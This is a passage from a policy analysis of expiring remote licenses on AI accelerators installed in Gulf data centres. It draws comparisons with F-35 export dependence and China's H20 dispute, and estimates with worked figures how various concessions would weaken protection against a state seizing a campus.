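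China was also trying to build up its own chipmakers, so it is hard to say how much the security complaint affected sales. Proof that the H20 had no kill switch would probably not have opened the market. But the dispute shows that a government can turn down computing power its companies badly want in order to depend less on a foreign supplier, at least when it has a domestic industry to favor.

### What F-35 buyers depend on

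European governments had a similar argument with Washington in March 2025, after the United States abruptly cut off military aid and intelligence to Ukraine. Newspapers in several countries asked whether the Americans could remotely disable the F-35 fighters they had sold to allies. The Pentagon office that runs the program answered, "There is no kill switch," according to Breaking Defense (2025). Belgium's chief of defense said he had no indication that this was possible, and the Swiss defense department said outsiders could not block the aircraft electronically.

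TWZ's *You Don’t Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s* found no evidence of a kill switch either, but argued that Washington didn't need one. Buyers have to send many sealed electronic components back to designated facilities for repair. An American-run network supplies the parts and loads the mission data that helps pilots avoid enemy air defenses. An air force cut off from this network and these repairs could fly some of its jets for a while on spare parts, but they would be much less likely to survive a war.

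In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from the F-35 program, mainly for buying Russian air-defense missiles, and withheld aircraft that Turkey had paid for. Israel is the only operator that negotiated away most of its dependence on the United States. It can run its jets outside the American network, install its own software and do its own heavy maintenance, though it still needs parts from abroad.

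Richard Aboulafia, an aviation analyst quoted by OPB (2025), took the rumors as a sign of lost trust even if the switch was a myth. Yet Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, expected about 600 F-35s to be based in Europe by 2035. Buyers evidently tolerate considerable dependence when no other aircraft is as good. An accelerator depends far less on its maker once installed, so a license would create a dependence that chip buyers do not have today, and it would resemble the switch that allied governments were so anxious to deny.

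### What people in the Gulf have said

Emirati and Saudi figures have talked publicly about export rules and their choice of American technology. None of the statements below concerns expiring licenses, so they give only indirect evidence of how either government would respond to such licenses.

Emirati officials mostly present their reliance on America as a decision they are happy with. Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador in Washington, said in May 2026 that his country had made a choice and was "doubling down on it". G42 sold its stakes in Chinese companies in 2024 after concluding that it "cannot work with both sides" and keep its access to American chips (The National, 2024). In February, an American official praised G42 for agreeing to build "a common operating picture" for policymakers in Washington (The National, 2026). That suggests the company accepts American monitoring, but allowing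 the US to shut down a data center would be a much larger concession.

Other remarks suggest that host countries would resist. *Like defence, AI a matter of 'national sovereignty'* (Dayanand, 2025) quotes the Emirati economy minister, Abdullah bin Touq Al Marri, as saying that every nation should budget for AI as it does for defense. He was talking about spending, but a minister who sees computing this way is unlikely to welcome a foreign veto over it. Eric Leandri, who runs the Abu Dhabi AI company Aleria, takes a middle position in The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity*. He wants governments to treat AI as critical national infrastructure, but says the Gulf doesn't need to recreate the world's whole technology industry.

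There is less evidence from Saudi Arabia. Ammar Alali, whose Saudi company cools data centers, told The National that tighter export controls could delay projects. His concern, as a supplier, is about deliveries, and no Saudi official seems to have spoken publicly about licenses on installed chips.

### Four objections to the license itself

The objection about sovereignty holds even if the issuer never refuses a renewal. A government that must ask a foreigner every month for permission to run its ministries' computers has given up some of its freedom to decide. The Swiss defense department made the same point about weapons when it stressed that Switzerland needs nobody's consent to use its weapons to defend itself. The objection is strongest for chips that the host or its companies have bought, and much weaker for an American company's chips, which the host has no right to run.

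A host may also fear a cutoff over an unrelated dispute. American policy on chips changes quickly. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the system, and formally rescinded it in November 2026, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The replacement added export license requirements for chips bound for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. If a Gulf company installs an accelerator in 2026 and uses it for five years, it will still be running under the next American president. No promise made today can guarantee that a future dispute over oil prices, Iran or Chinese investment won't delay a renewal.

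An accident could harm the hospitals and companies that rent the chips as easily as a political decision could. If one renewal in a thousand fails for technical reasons and nobody fixes the fault in time, the chance of at least one stoppage over five years is about 6 percent with monthly renewals and 0.5 percent with yearly ones. Owners can reduce the risk by renewing ten days early. Reber's post lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, but an issuer could require licenses only for the accelerators in large data centers.

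Reber also calls a built-in switch "a gift to hackers". He cites the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that had a government backdoor and in which researchers found serious flaws. The Clipper chip gave access to people's messages, whereas a license gives no access to the data on an accelerator. Someone who stole the signing key could let chips run but could not stop them.

Hackers could still do damage by preventing the issuer from renewing licenses. If licenses lasted thirty days and the issuer staggered their expiry dates, an attack that kept the issuer offline for fifteen days would stop half the chips it served, in every country at once. A second issuing office with its own copy of the key would make such an outage less likely, but would give thieves another place to steal the key from.

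### Whether Chinese chips are a real alternative

A host that dislikes these terms can threaten to buy from China. In September 2025, Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reported concern that a tracking requirement could drive foreign buyers to Huawei, but judged Huawei's chips far behind Nvidia's in quality and scale. By December, Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* described Huawei's Ascend 910C as still slower than Nvidia's chips but increasingly "serviceable".

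Chinese companies' behavior suggests the gap was still large in late 2026. They had ordered two million H200s, a chip that The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* places two generations behind Nvidia's best. When Washington restricted their use of American chips in foreign data centers that November, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Chinese chipmakers also have little to spare for the Gulf because demand at home far exceeds supply.

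Switching to Huawei's Ascend chips also carries legal risk. In May 2025 the US government warned that using them anywhere "risks violating" American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Few American cloud companies would rent space on a campus full of these chips, and G42 would risk losing the supply of American chips for which it gave up its Chinese partners.

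The more a host fears a cutoff, the less capable a Chinese chip has to be to compete with a licensed one. Suppose rents fall at the rate used in the worked example and the host expects a 5 percent chance each year of losing its licenses for good. The licensed chip is then worth about 14 percent less to the host than the same chip would be if it needed no license, so a Chinese chip with no lock would have to do at least 86 percent as much work for the same total cost. If the host put the yearly risk at 30 percent, half as much work would be enough.

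For now, a Gulf state that wants to train large models is mostly bluffing when it threatens to switch to Chinese chips. The threat is more credible from a country that needs only a few thousand chips to run trained models, or from one that the United States already refuses to supply. It will become more credible everywhere if Chinese production catches up with Chinese demand. Even then, the host would depend on a foreign supplier, and the Chinese government could require locks of its own.

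### What each concession costs in protection

The worked example makes it possible to roughly price most of the concessions an owner or issuer might offer. The table assumes the same one-gigawatt campus, the same even chance of breaking the lock after eighteen months, and an issuer that does not give in.

| Terms | State's expected gain from seizure, in billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Thirty-day license, no concession | 20.5 |
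| Six-month reserve for a tenth of the chips | 21.3 |
| Ninety-day license | 23.9 |
| Chips slow to 10 percent of full speed after thirty days | 25.3 |
| Six-month reserve for all the chips | 28.9 |
| One-year license | 37.7 |
| Three years of arbitration while the chips run | 55.4 |
| No license | 73.3 |

Longer license terms give the host time to settle a dispute and customers time to move their data. Ninety days is enough to fix many technical faults and resolve some diplomatic disputes, but it reduces protection by $3.4 billion. The longer term may offset part of that loss by easing the host's fear of a cutoff, which can itself prompt a seizure. In the worked example, the host expected $14.7 billion from its lawful use of the campus, so the longer term makes up for the lost protection if it raises the host's confidence in renewal by about 23 percentage points.

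A reserve of licenses held inside the country protects the host if the issuer fails or delays. If the state seized the site, a reserve for every chip would have the same effect as a longer license. In Petrie's firmware design, each license is tied to one chip, so the issuer could limit the reserve to the machines that serve hospitals and other essential users. The state could move its own work onto those machines, but they would be only a tenth of the campus. Petrie's later design would make a reserve harder to keep, because each license has to match a random number that the chip has just generated.

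If the host is made one of several signatories, the effect depends on how many of them must sign. If every party must sign, the host gains only the power to stop the chips, which it already has through the electricity supply. If any one signature is enough, the license offers no protection. Arrangements in between are more useful. If three of five parties must sign, including the host, a host that seizes the data center needs two of the other four to give in. If each has a 25 percent chance of doing so and they decide independently, the host's chance of getting two is 26 percent. That is almost the same as with a single issuer that has a 25 percent chance of giving in, but Washington could no longer cut off the campus alone. If only two of three parties must sign, the host's chance rises to 44 percent and its expected gain to $43.6 billion. The host's chances would be higher if the other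 parties all depended on its oil.

Listing the grounds for refusing renewal in the contract most directly answers the host's fear of losing its licenses over an unrelated quarrel. It may also strengthen the license by making it harder for officials to give in to pressure. The list is hard to draft. If it mentioned only decrees and armed force, the issuer would have to keep renewing after a forced sale, or while host officials were threatening the local managers. A broader ground, that the owner no longer controls who uses the chips, would cover these cases but leave more room for abuse. The host would also have to believe that the issuer would follow the list. Washington could order an American issuer to refuse a renewal that the contract required, just as European sanctions forced leasing companies to end their Russian contracts in 2022.

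Arbitration would let someone outside the dispute decide whether the grounds for refusing a license applied. How much this would weaken protection depends on whether the chips run in the meantime. The London court needed more than three years to rule on Russia's airliners, and a state that could use a campus for that long would get about three-quarters of the value it would get if the chips needed no license. If the chips ran but the panel had to rule within sixty days, arbitration would weaken protection no more than a ninety-day license does. Alternatively, the chips could stop, and the issuer could deposit money in advance to compensate the host if the refusal proved wrongful. In the worked example, the host lawfully uses a fifth of the campus, and sixty days of lost computing on that fifth would come to about $0.7 billion.

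Slowing the chips would spare customers a sudden stop. At 10 percent of full speed, half a million accelerators still do the work of 50,000, which might keep essential services going but would also interest a state that had seized them. Slowed chips may use a lot of electricity for the work they do, so the figure in the table is probably somewhat high. Slowing them gradually from full speed to zero over the ninety days after expiry would give customers three months to leave and add only about $2.6 billion to the state's gain.

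The owner and issuer could also exempt chips that the host's own companies have bought. G42 reportedly gets a fifth of the Emirati quota. Exempting its chips would remove the strongest objection about sovereignty and barely weaken the protection, because the Emirati national security adviser already controls G42 and the state has no need to seize its chips. However, the exemption would do nothing against smuggling, which Foster's planned licenses are meant to combat, and it would leave the state with thousands of similar chips that its engineers could openly take apart.

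### What the host might get in return

Supporters of licenses can reply that a host benefits from agreeing to chips that would stop working after a seizure, because this makes its promise not to seize a campus more believable. A government can't easily prove that it will keep such a promise, and its successor may feel differently anyway. With licenses in place, owners, lenders and insurers might accept a site they would otherwise refuse, or ask for less money to cover the risk.

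In the Russian insurance case, insurers calculated a rate of $900,000 a year for each $100 million of cover. At that rate, insuring a campus that cost $44 billion would cost about $400 million a year. If insurers charged a quarter less because the chips had expiring licenses, the owner would save about $100 million a year. No insurer seems to have offered such a discount, and insurers might hesitate to do so because a license could add a new risk of stoppage.

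Security could also help a host compete for campuses. Chiara Spina, who teaches at the business school Insead, told The National that the UAE's advantage would lie in data centers that "proved to be extremely safe". American companies have other places to build, and in November 2026 Trump threatened to tax those that build abroad. A host that offered better protection could use it to make its case to the companies and to Washington.

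This reply is weak for the UAE at present. Eight American companies can already bring chips into the country without an export license, as can G42 until at least April 2027, and none of them has to accept expiring chip licenses in exchange. The Emirati government would give up some control for investment it is getting anyway. A country that has more trouble attracting American companies, because of a recent coup or a history of confiscation, would have more to gain.
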